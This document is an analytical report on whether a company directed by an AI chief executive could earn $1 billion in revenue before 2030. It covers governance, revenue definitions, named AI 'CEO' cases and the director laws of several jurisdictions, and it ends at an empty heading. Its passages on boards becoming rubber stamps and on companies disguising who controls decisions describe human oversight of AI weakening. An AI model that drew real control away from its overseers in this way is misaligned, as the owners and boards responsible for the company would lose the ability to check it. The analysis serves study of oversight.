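# Could a company run by an AI chief executive reach $1 billion in revenue before 2030?

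## The question, and what a chief executive does

An AI-run company is a firm in which artificial intelligence, rather than a human executive, makes most of the important operating and strategic decisions. The question is whether such a company will take in $1 billion of revenue before 1 January 2030. The answer depends on that deadline, what counts as the company, how much of the decision-making the AI must do, and what the $1 billion measures.

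The company could be a start-up directed by an AI from its first day or an established corporation that replaced its human chief executive with one, as long as the AI directs the whole firm and not just one department. The AI's role is much harder to define. Software that sets the prices, the budget and the hiring plan may well be running the firm even if a human signs the papers, while software that only drafts a chief executive's emails is not. Judging the cases in between requires a clear test. Companies report revenue by financial year, so the natural reading of the target is $1 billion in sales within one such year. Adding up several years' sales would make it much easier to reach.

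### How a company divides its decisions

Shareholders own a company but do not manage it. They put up money, share in the gains and elect the directors, who together form the board. The board holds the ultimate legal power over the company's management, and it uses that power mostly by choosing a chief executive to run the company. The chief executive is an officer, meaning a senior executive who acts under the board's authority, and delegates parts of the work to other executives and their staff.

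Business Roundtable's *Principles of Corporate Governance* (2016), guidance from an association of US chief executives, describes the usual American arrangement. Management develops the strategy and carries it out, while the board approves it and monitors the results. Senior managers write the annual budget and the board reviews it. The association calls directors "diligent monitors, but not managers". Directors handle a few matters themselves, such as executive pay and the relationship with the outside auditor, and may become more involved in operations during a crisis. Business Roundtable concedes that the line between overseeing and managing is not always precise.

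Suppose a firm is considering buying a rival. Staff collect the figures, the chief executive decides the deal is worth proposing and negotiates the terms, and the board approves or rejects it. Sometimes the shareholders vote as well. All of them take part in the decision, but the chief executive chooses which deal the others consider.

Board structures differ in other countries. The 2023 G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance cover two designs. In a one-tier system, a single board includes both executives and outside directors. In a two-tier system, a supervisory board, which often includes employee representatives, oversees a separate management board of executives and usually appoints its members. Under either design, the principles make the board responsible for guiding strategy, overseeing large investments and acquisitions, and selecting, monitoring and if necessary replacing the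 chief executive.

An AI could therefore do a chief executive's work under a human board, as human chief executives do now. The more the humans above it intervene, the more they are running the company themselves. In a small private firm, one person can own all the shares, be the only board member and manage the business. If that person hands the management to an AI, how much the AI decides depends only on the owner's habits.

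### The chief executive's jobs

The *Chief Executives* entry in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes people who set policy and provide overall direction "within guidelines set up by a board of directors". The entry also covers finance chiefs and the heads of public bodies, so some of its tasks have little to do with business, but together with Business Roundtable's account it gives a fair picture of the work.

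A chief executive's first job is to set strategy, which includes deciding which products to sell, to whom and at what price, and when to abandon a failing plan. Companies have more uses for cash than they can fund, so the chief executive also recommends how much to spend on expanding the existing business or buying another firm, whether to sell a division, and how much to return to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases. The board makes the final decision. Chief executives also appoint department heads, assign responsibilities, and remove those who perform badly.

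Much of the chief executive's remaining work is negotiating or approving contracts with suppliers, distributors and government agencies, giving speeches, and acting as a go-between for the company and its shareholders. The board also expects budgets to approve, regular reports on how the business is doing, and warning of serious risks.

In O*NET's survey, 95% of the chief executives who responded reported a lot of freedom to make decisions, and 90% reported face-to-face discussions every day. Porter and Nohria (2018) tracked 27 heads of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks each. Meetings took up 72% of their working time, according to BloombergQuint's summary of the findings. Of that meeting time, 55% was with senior executives inside the company, 3% with customers and 1% with suppliers.

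Those proportions describe large firms, and the founder of a ten-person start-up may spend most of the week selling. But they suggest that the chief executive of a large firm works largely through other managers. Porter and Nohria describe the role as combining direct decisions with indirect means such as strategy and culture. An AI that picked the right acquisition every time would still need to get several thousand people to act on its choices, unless the company had replaced most of them with software.

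### AI agents and harnesses

The systems that might take over this work are AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, email, code and payments. A model by itself only takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so it needs software around it, called a harness, to act. The harness gives the model the goal and a list of available tools. When the model writes an instruction to send an email or pay an invoice, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. This loop can run for hours or days. The harness also stores notes, because the model does not remember earlier sessions. It starts the model on a schedule and limits what the model may do, for instance by blocking payments above a set amount.

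The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work alone or in large teams. According to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on stage in May 2026 that he expected developers to direct groups of the company's Claude models, with higher-level agents passing subtasks to lower-level ones, and spoke of models beginning to treat "entire business units" as a task.

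He also gave a reason progress at programming may not carry over evenly to management. Models improved fast at code because a computer can immediately test whether a program works. Security and design quality can't be checked as quickly, and training on them has gone more slowly. A chief executive's decisions look even harder to check, since it may take years to learn whether an acquisition was wise, and people will still argue about it then.

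### Revenue, and the figures that resemble it

Revenue is what a company earns from sales in a period, before subtracting costs. News stories about fast-growing firms often feature other billion-dollar figures, which differ from revenue by enough to determine the forecast.

An imaginary travel site arranges hotel bookings and keeps a 10% commission. Over one year its customers book $200 million of rooms. The site grows quickly, so December is by far its best month, with $4 million in commissions. At the end of the year investors pay $50 million for a 5% stake.

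| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gross payment volume | $200 million | The full price of all the rooms customers booked |
| Revenue | $20 million | The site's 10% commission |
| Profit | A loss of $5 million | Revenue minus $25 million of costs |
| Run-rate revenue | $48 million | December's $4 million multiplied by 12 |
| Valuation | $1 billion | $50 million for 5%, so $1 billion for the whole |

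A headline could fairly call this a billion-dollar company, yet at the same commission it would need to handle $10 billion of bookings in a year, fifty times its actual volume, to earn $1 billion in revenue. A firm that buys goods and resells them on its own account can usually count the full sale price, so a shopkeeper reaches a given revenue on far less trade than an agent does. (The shopkeeper's profit may be tiny, but the question sets no condition on profit.)

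Payment volume is easy to advertise. Composer, an automated trading platform, advertised more than $1 billion in trading volume when it sponsored *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (Armstrong, 2024). That figure is the value of customers' trades, so it doesn't show how much Composer earned.

Run-rate revenue also misleads because it assumes that a recent month or quarter will repeat for a year. Growth rates can be annualized in the same way. In May 2026, Amodei told an audience that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "if you were to annualize it", according to traeai. Sales need only roughly triple in a quarter to produce that figure, since four such quarters in a row would multiply them by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Amodei hoped that the pace would not last.

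Valuation is furthest from revenue. It is the price investors put on the whole company, based on what they expect it to earn in the future, perhaps many years later. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, repeated the investor Vinod Khosla's line that a "zero million dollar startup" differs greatly from a "zero billion dollar startup". Both have zero revenue, but the second could become a much bigger business.

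Two older cases in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) show that a company's price, staff size and earnings can be only loosely related. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees. That price did not require Instagram to have sold anything. The dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder, Markus Frind, as the only worker. When he sold it for $575 million in 2015, it had about 75 employees.

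### One-person companies and AI-run companies

The best-known predictions about AI and billion-dollar companies concern headcount. A one-person company has a single human worker, who still makes the main decisions however much of the labour AI does. Altman made the idea famous in an interview with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. Altman said that he and his friends who run technology companies had a betting pool on the first year there would be "a one-person billion-dollar company". Confino took the billion to mean valuation, and the longer quotation in Armstrong supports that reading because Altman had just predicted "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations".

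At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Amodei was asked when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear. He answered "2026", according to the financial news site Benzinga, and gave himself a 70% to 80% chance of being right. At the following year's conference he said the prediction was on track, Eastern Eye reported, although it had not yet come true. In traeai's account, he pointed to two-person start-ups valued at $1 billion and to solo founders in the hundreds of millions, without naming the companies. The measure is again valuation rather than revenue.

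Neither man predicted that the AI would be in charge. The investors and founders who discussed the idea with Confino mostly imagined a gifted human running the company, with AI doing the work under them. James Currier of the venture capital firm NFX, who thought a team of three was more likely than a single person, wanted founders "prone to a stroke of genius". Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who studies trust in AI, expected founders to keep the riskiest tasks, such as analysing a contract with a major client, away from AI. Headcount is also easy to understate. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder, warned that somebody might claim the one-person record while contractors did the design and coding.

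Whether an AI runs a company is a separate question from how many people the company employs. A retailer with 10,000 warehouse workers would be AI-run if an AI made its main decisions. A one-person company whose founder directs 500 agents but personally makes every important decision is run by a human. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on the two ideas. will_aldred (2024) asked when a company above a given market value would be openly run by an AI CEO, while *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation before 2030?* (2025) covers one-person companies.

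Altman has also discussed companies run by an AI. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that it would be "shame on me" if another big company had an AI CEO before OpenAI did. When Cowen suggested that the AI would run only parts of the company, Altman replied that he meant the whole thing, at least eventually. Cowen objected that the public role of a chief executive was becoming more important, and Altman proposed keeping that role himself while the AI made the decisions. This is much closer to the question than the betting pool is, and it has little to do with the number of employees.

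The title "AI CEO" is little evidence that a system does a chief executive's job, because companies already use it for weaker systems. On 9 November 2026 Skyfall AI announced a product called Steve as the world's first AI CEO. Steve is a harness with a team of specialist agents that can run small online businesses. According to the announcement, a human owner "still sets the direction" and makes the business-critical decisions, which are the chief executive's jobs.

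### The time left

The deadline is just over three years from early December 2026. A company whose financial year follows the calendar has three full years left, 2027, 2028 and 2029. To reach $1 billion in revenue in 2029, it would have to average about $2.7 million in sales a day from 1 January. A start-up that first reached a $1 billion annual run rate in December 2029 would have sold about $83 million that month and could still fall far short for the year. An established company might already have the sales and need only an AI chief executive. Companies generally publish their annual accounts some months after the year ends, so even a clear success in 2029 might not be confirmed until 2030.

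## How to tell whether an AI runs a company

A company's accounts show how much it earned but not who ran it. Economists who study organisations have faced the same problem with human managers, because the person with the title or the legal right to decide sometimes has little influence over what the company does. Two of their papers provide most of what is needed to test whether an AI runs a company.

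### The four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split a business decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing how to use the company's resources, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how well the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly. The same people usually initiate and implement, so Fama and Jensen group those two steps as "decision management" and the other two as "decision control". When a chief executive proposes and negotiates a takeover and the board votes on it, the chief executive exercises decision management and the board exercises decision control.

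Managers who own few of a company's shares lose little from a bad decision, so they may be careless or self-serving. Fama and Jensen argued that large companies survive this problem by giving management and control to different people, with the board holding ultimate control. A small firm can safely combine the two when its manager is also its owner, because she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

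An AI chief executive ordinarily owns no shares, so shareholders have the same reason to keep a separate board above it. The four steps also help distinguish an AI chief executive from ordinary automation. Software that only implements decisions, for instance by packing orders or answering customers, does not set the company's direction.

Board votes are harder to interpret, because a board that agrees with its chief executive and a board that simply defers both approve everything. An outsider reading the minutes would see the same votes in either case. Fama and Jensen acknowledge that chief executives seem to dominate some companies, but they suspect that this usually reflects skill at working with the board, and they point out that boards regularly remove executives who had looked dominant.

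### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains the difference between those two boards. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what the organisation decides. Real authority depends mostly on who has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one project is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite. That one is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a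 number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her own investigation

In the middle case, the superior is a rubber stamp. She has the right to refuse her subordinate's recommendation, but because she is uninformed, she would gain nothing by refusing and would probably end up worse off by choosing for herself. She therefore accepts it, so the subordinate has real authority over the decision while she keeps the formal authority.

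Suppose an AI chief executive is informed about 90% of proposals and its human board about 10%. The board's choice prevails in the 10% of cases where it is informed. The AI's choice prevails in the 81% where it is informed and the board is not (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act. The board therefore has formal authority over all the decisions but real authority over only a tenth of them.

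As an AI gets better and its board trusts it more, the board has less reason to check its work, and control can pass to the AI without any change in anybody's legal rights. In the model, a superior gains (1 − *αe*)*B* from becoming informed, before the cost of investigating. That gain is 0.75*B* with a mediocre subordinate whose interests match hers only loosely (*α* and *e* both 0.5), but only 0.19*B* with a capable and well-aligned one (both 0.9). Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. An AI that sent a part-time board fifty proposals a day would create the first two conditions by itself.

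A superior who knows little can avoid being a rubber stamp by refusing to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves that it isn't one of the disastrous options. A board that insisted on evidence it could check would keep some real authority over an AI, even if it could never have come up with the proposals itself. The model also assumes that a subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, which may not be true of an AI. Rubber-stamping doesn't require that assumption, though, only that the subordinate knows more than the superior and that their interests match to some degree.

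### Five measures of control

A test can start by listing a company's executive decisions over a year and the amount of money at stake in each. Executive decisions are those that a human chief executive of a similar firm would make or take to the board. The main measure is the share of the total money at stake that was in decisions the AI both initiated and settled. The AI initiates a decision by making the proposal, and settles it if the company then does what the AI chose, even if a board had to approve it first. If a human executive chooses from a list of options the AI drew up, the human has settled the decision.

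The list has to leave out routine transactions. Retailers have long used software that reorders goods when stock runs low. In a year those orders could add up to more than everything else the company spends, but no chief executive looks at them individually. The list should include decisions about how much to spend on stock in total and on which kinds of goods.

The second measure is how often humans override the AI by rejecting, reversing or rewriting its choices. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents on real businesses, has an agent called Luna running a small shop there. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna accepted the description "de facto CEO" but also told the interviewer that it sends large purchases and changes in opening hours to Andon Labs staff for approval. Luna kept reordering bottled water until one of them, Leah Stamm, questioned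 it, and the shop switched to free tap water. That was an override. Stamm had also told Luna to do its own analysis and stop deferring every decision, which shows why a low override rate can mislead: humans have nothing to overrule if the AI always asks what they want first. (The AI's own account of its position is weak evidence too. Luna claimed to own the shop and later in the same interview named Andon Labs as the sole owner.)

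It also matters who sets the AI's goals and in how much detail. A board can tell an AI to increase long-term profit and let it work out the strategy, much as boards do with human chief executives. But if someone gives the AI weekly instructions, such as to open three branches in Texas and cut prices by 5%, that person is the chief executive.

Another test is how often people use their power to change or dismiss the AI. A board can fire a human chief executive but can't edit their judgement, whereas whoever operates an AI's harness can rewrite its instructions, replace the underlying model or cut off its access to the bank account within minutes. The AI can still run the company if the operator never uses this power, just as a human chief executive can run a company whose board could fire them. If the operator uses it frequently, the operator is in effect managing the company.

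The last measure is whether the company would make nearly the same decisions if its senior human executive left and nobody replaced them. If it would, that executive had little real authority.

| Measure | What an outsider could examine | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions, by money | Time-stamped logs of proposals, compared with board minutes and signed contracts | A human suggests the idea privately and the AI then "proposes" it |
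| Overrides | Rejected and edited proposals in the logs, and accounts from former staff | Managers steer the AI beforehand, so it never proposes anything they would reject |
| Goals | Dated copies of the AI's instructions | The company publishes a broad mission and hides the detailed orders |
| Power to change or dismiss | Lists of who can edit the harness, and the dates of each edit | A contractor or parent company makes the edits |
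| Removal of the human executive | Decisions made during an illness or after a resignation | The executive stays on as an "adviser", or takes leave in a quiet month |

Most of this evidence is held inside the company. The best source would be an independent auditor with access to the logs, ideally one who agreed before the year began on which decisions to count and how to value them. Without an audit, outsiders would have to rely on court filings, regulators' findings and unplanned events. For example, if the AI went offline for three days and the humans ran the company without difficulty, that would be good evidence that the humans had been in charge.

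### Three levels

The phrase "run by an AI" covers three levels of control:

- **Level A:** an AI holds the title of chief executive.
- **Level B:** an AI makes most of the executive decisions, under a human board that approves the major ones.
- **Level C:** humans do only what the law compels them to do.

A company counts as AI-run at level B or C. Level B requires the AI to initiate and settle more than half of the executive decisions, weighted by the money involved, over a full financial year. The other four measures are checks on whether that share is genuine. Skyfall's Steve has the title of chief executive but doesn't reach level B, because its human owner keeps the business-critical decisions.

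Level C is much stricter. It allows a human director to sign a document when a statute requires a human signature, but not to send a proposal back for improvement without a legal duty to do so. Few owners of a billion-dollar business would want to be that passive. Level B is closer to how large companies already work, except that the chief executive is an AI.

### Companies that have already given an AI a title

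In 2022, NetDragon Websoft, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese developer of online games and classroom technology, made an AI called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its subsidiary Fujian NetDragon Websoft. *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise* (Cheng, 2022) reports that Tang Yu's AI team handled 90% of the company's reviews of staff leave, sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and completed about 1,300 internal rewards and demerits. Yu Le, who ran the programme, told Cheng that Tang Yu would need to gather data for a long time before it could make decisions independently. In an April 2024 notice, NetDragon (2024) still called Tang Yu its rotating CEO, but also described it as an "AI analyst" and celebrated its award as China's best virtual employee. Both accounts describe mainly administrative duties, and neither mentions Tang Yu choosing a product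 or an acquisition.

NetDragon's *Announcement of Final Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* reports group revenue of 7,866 million yuan, which PocketGamer.biz's *NetDragon announces 2022 full-year financial results* converted to $1.14 billion. Cheng describes Tang Yu as chief executive of the listed group. If that description is correct and holding the title is enough, a company with an AI chief executive had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2022.

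But Tang Yu held the title for only about four months of that year. In 2023, its first full year, the group's revenue was 7,101 million yuan, according to NetDragon's *Annual Report*. That is almost exactly $1 billion at 7.1 yuan to the dollar, so whether the group passed $1 billion depends on the exchange rate used. The subsidiary probably earned much less than the group. More than half of the group's 2022 revenue came from its education business, including Promethean, which sells interactive panels to schools in the US, Britain and other countries. Gaming brought in 3,430 million yuan, or about $500 million, and $543 million in 2024, according to Bamboo Works. By 2025 the whole group's revenue had fallen to 4.5 billion yuan (NetDragon, 2026), well below $1 billion.

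Dictador, a luxury rum maker, also gave the title of chief executive to a humanoid robot, named Mika, in 2022. A luxury rum brand is unlikely to reach $1 billion in sales, and the title alone would put the company no higher than level A.

Two much larger organisations have brought an AI into the boardroom. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns large energy and transport companies. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presented an AI called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI joined in September 2025 and took part in six of the seven board meetings held in the rest of the year, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The board has eight members and decides by simple majority. If all eight vote, SKAI's vote changes the result only when the other seven split four to three. The vote is also legally doubtful, because Kazakh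 law limits directorships to natural persons, as *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) pointed out.

An AI with one board seat, such as SKAI at Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna fund, would not be acting as chief executive even if it voted on everything, because a director's work is mostly decision control (approving and monitoring decisions). The fund has a human chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, and the government, its only shareholder, appoints both him and the board, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that SKAI contributed procurement figures at its first meeting, including a 75% rise in the fund's support for domestic producers. Treating SKAI's appointment as evidence that an AI runs the fund would wrongly suggest that an AI-run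 company had already passed $1 billion in revenue, since the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Holds a Meeting of the Board of Directors of Samruk-Kazyna* estimates the fund's 2025 revenue at 19.1 trillion tenge, or more than $35 billion.

International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave an AI called Aiden Insight a place in its boardroom in February 2024. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) called it an AI board member and compared it with Vital, an AI that the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures put on its board in 2014. But Aiden is a non-voting observer, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. In November 2024, IHC (2024) credited it with recommending that the company give priority to managing the money its customers owed, advice the humans were free to ignore. IHC's annual revenue is far above $1 billion, although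 the $238 billion figure in Fortune (2024) is its stock market value, not its sales.

Samruk-Kazyna and IHC were already enormous before they introduced their AIs, and neither AI holds the title of chief executive. NetDragon's AI does hold the title, but its duties include reviewing leave requests. Level A can be set aside because any of these companies could meet it with a press release, which makes it too weak for a forecast about AI running companies.

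### Ten decisions at an invented retailer

A hypothetical furniture retailer has an AI with the title of chief executive and a board of three humans. Over one year the company makes ten large decisions, with $500 million at stake. Local law requires the board to vote on only two of them, the purchase of a rival and the dividend.

| Decision | At stake | Proposed by | What happened | Did the AI initiate and settle it? |
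|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock budget for the year | $180 million | AI | Went ahead without review | Yes |
| Purchase of a rival | $90 million | Board chair | AI negotiated, board approved | No |
| New warehouse | $60 million | AI | Board reviewed and approved it | Yes |
| Price cuts | $50 million | AI | Went ahead without review | Yes |
| Advertising budget | $40 million | AI | Went ahead without review | Yes |
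| Dividend | $30 million | AI | Board approved it, as the law requires | Yes |
| Delivery contract | $20 million | AI | Went ahead without review | Yes |
| New website | $15 million | AI | Went ahead without review | Yes |
| Closing the lighting range | $10 million | AI | Board rejected it | No |
| New head of operations | $5 million | AI | Board chose another candidate | No |

The AI's title is enough for the retailer to reach level A. The retailer also reaches level B, because the AI initiated and settled seven decisions worth $395 million, or 79% of the money. It fails level C because the chair proposed the takeover and the board chose to review the warehouse, the lighting range and the new manager, though no law required it to.

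The board overrode two of the AI's nine proposals, or 22%. Those two proposals accounted for $15 million of the $410 million, or less than 4%. A journalist could accurately report either figure, but the two would give readers opposite impressions.

If the chair had also dictated the stock budget, the AI would still have settled six of the ten decisions, but those six would be worth only $215 million, or 43% of the total, and the company would fall short of level B. Weighting by money stops a company from raising its score with small choices. It also gives whoever values the decisions a lot of influence over the score, because nobody can say exactly how much is at stake in a price cut.

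### The chief executive who nearly always takes the AI's advice

The hardest case to judge is a human chief executive who accepts an AI's recommendations 98% of the time. Records of that rate can't establish who runs the company, because they don't include her reasons for accepting. If she studies each recommendation and finds that she agrees, she has the real authority and the AI is an excellent adviser. But the AI has the real authority if she approves its recommendations because she has no means of judging them.

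If a human executive approves the AI's recommendations, her workload gives some indication of who runs the company. If she approves 200 recommendations in a 40-hour week, she can spend an average of at most 12 minutes on each. It also matters whether she has her own sources of information or only the AI's summary, and who drew up the options. If the AI discards fifty possible acquisitions and shows her two, it has already made most of the decision.

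A more direct test would be to plant mistakes. With the board's consent, an auditor could mix some flawed recommendations in with the AI's real ones and stop them before anybody acted on them. If the person who approves the recommendations caught most of the flaws, her approval would be a real check on the AI. If she approved the flawed recommendations as readily as the sound ones, she would be a rubber stamp in the sense that Aghion and Tirole describe.

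The 2% of advice she rejects could still be important. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior steps in afterwards only when the loss would exceed the cost of reversing course. A chief executive who works this way might intervene once a year to stop a ruinous takeover, and that refusal could affect the company's finances more than hundreds of approvals.

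Her company should count as level B only if she approves the planted mistakes, the AI draws up the options, and the business would carry on much the same without her. Without that evidence, it is safer to treat the company as human-run. Otherwise any firm whose chief executive consults an AI every day could claim to be the first AI-run company.

### Wording a resolution rule

Forecasters need a rule that people who disagree about AI could apply to the same company and get the same answer. One workable version is:

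The answer is yes if an AI directs a company at level B or C throughout a financial year ending on or before 31 December 2029, and the company earns at least $1 billion in revenue from outside customers that year. Revenue from subsidiaries counts only if the same AI also directs them at level B or C. Revenue in other currencies is converted to dollars at the year's average exchange rate. At least one source independent of the company must confirm the AI's control, and the evidence must be public by 31 December 2030.

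Under this rule, an AI-run subsidiary can qualify on its own sales but not on its parent's revenue. Even if Tang Yu had made every important decision at Fujian NetDragon Websoft, the group's sales of classroom panels would not have counted. Sales to sister companies don't count either, because a parent could create as many of those sales as it liked. If an AI directs a holding company, the total excludes revenue from subsidiaries whose human managers still make their own main decisions.

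Run-rate revenue doesn't qualify. The AI must also be in charge for the whole financial year, so an established company can't appoint one in December and count the previous eleven months' revenue. The company can upgrade the AI to a newer model during the year, as long as humans don't take over in between. Companies will replace their models often, so restarting the year at each upgrade would exclude nearly all of them.

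Undisclosed control is the hardest part to handle. A company might hide its AI's role because it fears customers or regulators, or exaggerate it for publicity. will_aldred's Metaculus question avoids the first problem by requiring that an AI CEO "openly" run the company. The rule above doesn't require the company to admit the AI's control, so a court case, a regulator's report or a journalist with the decision logs could establish it. If the proof emerged only in 2033, the forecast would already have resolved as no, even though an AI-run company had reached $1 billion in time.

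## What the law requires of directors and officers

Most company statutes reserve some or all board seats for humans, but many American ones let each company choose its officers, including the chief executive, and define their roles. An AI could therefore make most of a company's decisions without anyone breaking the rules on who may hold office, as long as humans fill the posts that carry legal duties. But courts can hold those humans responsible for how they use the AI, which limits how passive they can be.

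### Who may be a director

Most of the largest listed US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction, and each director must be "a natural person", meaning a human rather than a company. A board needs only one director. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically, so a sole director could approve an AI's proposals by email. She could delay when her consent takes effect, but by no more than 60 days, so she could not approve a year's proposals in advance.

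The section allows a company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, to transfer the board's powers and duties to some other "person or persons". An AI cannot be the recipient, because the duties transfer along with the powers, and software is not a person in law and cannot owe anybody a duty. An AI also cannot found a corporation by itself, because the Delaware Code gives that right to a "person, partnership, association or corporation".

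Many other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that an American Bar Association committee maintains. Siewe reports in *The Model Business Corporation Act at 75* that 36 jurisdictions have adopted all or part of it, and that it governs more corporations than Delaware's law does. The Act reserves board seats for "individuals", which again means humans. The Washington State Legislature's *Number and election of directors* has the same rule but lets shareholders agree to have no board. Such an agreement could help an AI-run company, but under the Model Act all the shareholders must sign it, it lapses if the company goes public, and anyone who takes over the board's powers also takes on a director's liability.

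British law is looser. The *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person, and its official notes explain that any legal person, including another company, can fill the other seats. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot take one of those seats either. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one within a set period of one to three months, and ignoring the order is an offence. Parliament has passed a stricter rule, section 156A, which would require every director to be human unless regulations made an exception, but as of August 2026 it was in force only for limited purposes.

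The UK has also made it harder to hide an AI's role behind an invented human director. Companies House (2025), the company registrar, began requiring directors to verify their identity on 18 November 2025, with a 12-month transition. *Companies House reform*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that only a human's identity can be verified. Companies House says checks on companies that serve as directors will start later. An unverified person who acts as a director commits an offence, but their acts still bind the company.

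A German company cannot lawfully appoint an AI as either a director or a chief executive. Public companies there use the two-tier system, and the chief executive sits on the management board. Section 76 of the stock corporation law, as translated in LawEuro's *Stock Corporation Act* (2021), requires this board to run the company "on its own responsibility". The German text, which the University of Münster reprints, allows only natural persons with full legal capacity to be members. The law on private limited companies sets the same condition for managing directors, as the translation *§ 6 Directors* shows.

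| Law | Who may sit on the board | Who may be chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Humans only | No express rule |
| Model Act | Humans only, though shareholders of a private company can agree to have no board | The text refers to electing "individuals" to offices |
| UK | At least one human, and other legal persons in the remaining seats | No separate rule, but a chief executive who sits on the board is a director |
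| Germany | Humans only | Humans only, because the chief executive sits on the management board |

### Why an AI cannot simply be an officer

Section 142 of the Delaware Code lets a corporation choose its officers and set their titles and duties, either in its bylaws (its internal rules) or by a decision of its board. One person can hold several offices, and failing to elect officers does not affect the corporation. The section does not require a chief executive. Section 141 requires directors to be natural persons, but section 142 does not require this of officers.

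Delaware law does not appear to let an AI be chief executive. Its section on officers is written throughout as if an officer is a person, who can die or resign by written notice. It also requires a company to have enough officers to sign share certificates and the documents it files with the state, and one of them must keep the minutes of meetings. Software can produce a signature or a set of minutes, but the company still needs someone to be responsible if the signature was unauthorised or the minutes are false.

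In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the company the same duties of care and loyalty as directors do. Shareholders can sue an officer who breaks those duties, and anyone from outside Delaware who accepts a senior office at a Delaware company automatically consents to being sued in the state's courts. An AI has no legal capacity to accept an office or consent to anything, and even if a court allowed a case against it to proceed, it would have no money to pay damages.

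The law of agency, which governs how one party acts on another's behalf, leads to the same result. A company's officers are its agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship between persons, who must be able to hold rights and owe obligations. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI "chief executive" is legally the company's equipment.

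The AI can still do business for the company. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms or knew about the deal. The contract binds the company that used the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline responsible for its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

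An AI could therefore negotiate thousands of supply contracts a day, and the company would have to honour them. Proving the AI's authority to a cautious counterparty would be harder. A bank lending $200 million usually wants a certificate, signed by an officer, showing that the board approved the loan. The person who signs it can face a claim if it is false.

### What the chief executive of a public company must certify

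Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act adds a personal burden for officers of companies that file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including every US company listed on an American stock exchange.

Under section 302, the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer, or people doing equivalent jobs, must certify each quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls (the procedures that keep its records accurate) and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. SEC rules do not let them have someone else sign under a power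 of attorney.

Section 906 requires a second certificate. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful. These penalties make sense only for a human signer. If a listed company gave an AI the title of chief executive, it would still need a human to sign as principal executive officer.

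These certificates don't rule out an AI-run listed company, because they cover the accuracy of the reports and the controls behind them, not who chose the strategy. A human officer could do nothing but check the accounts while an AI decided what to sell, where to expand and how much to borrow. She would need to understand the AI well enough to vouch for the controls on it, especially if it also kept the books.

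A private company doesn't need these certificates unless it has to file reports with the SEC. Many companies pass $1 billion in revenue while still private, so a start-up could reach the target without anyone signing one.

### How far a board can delegate

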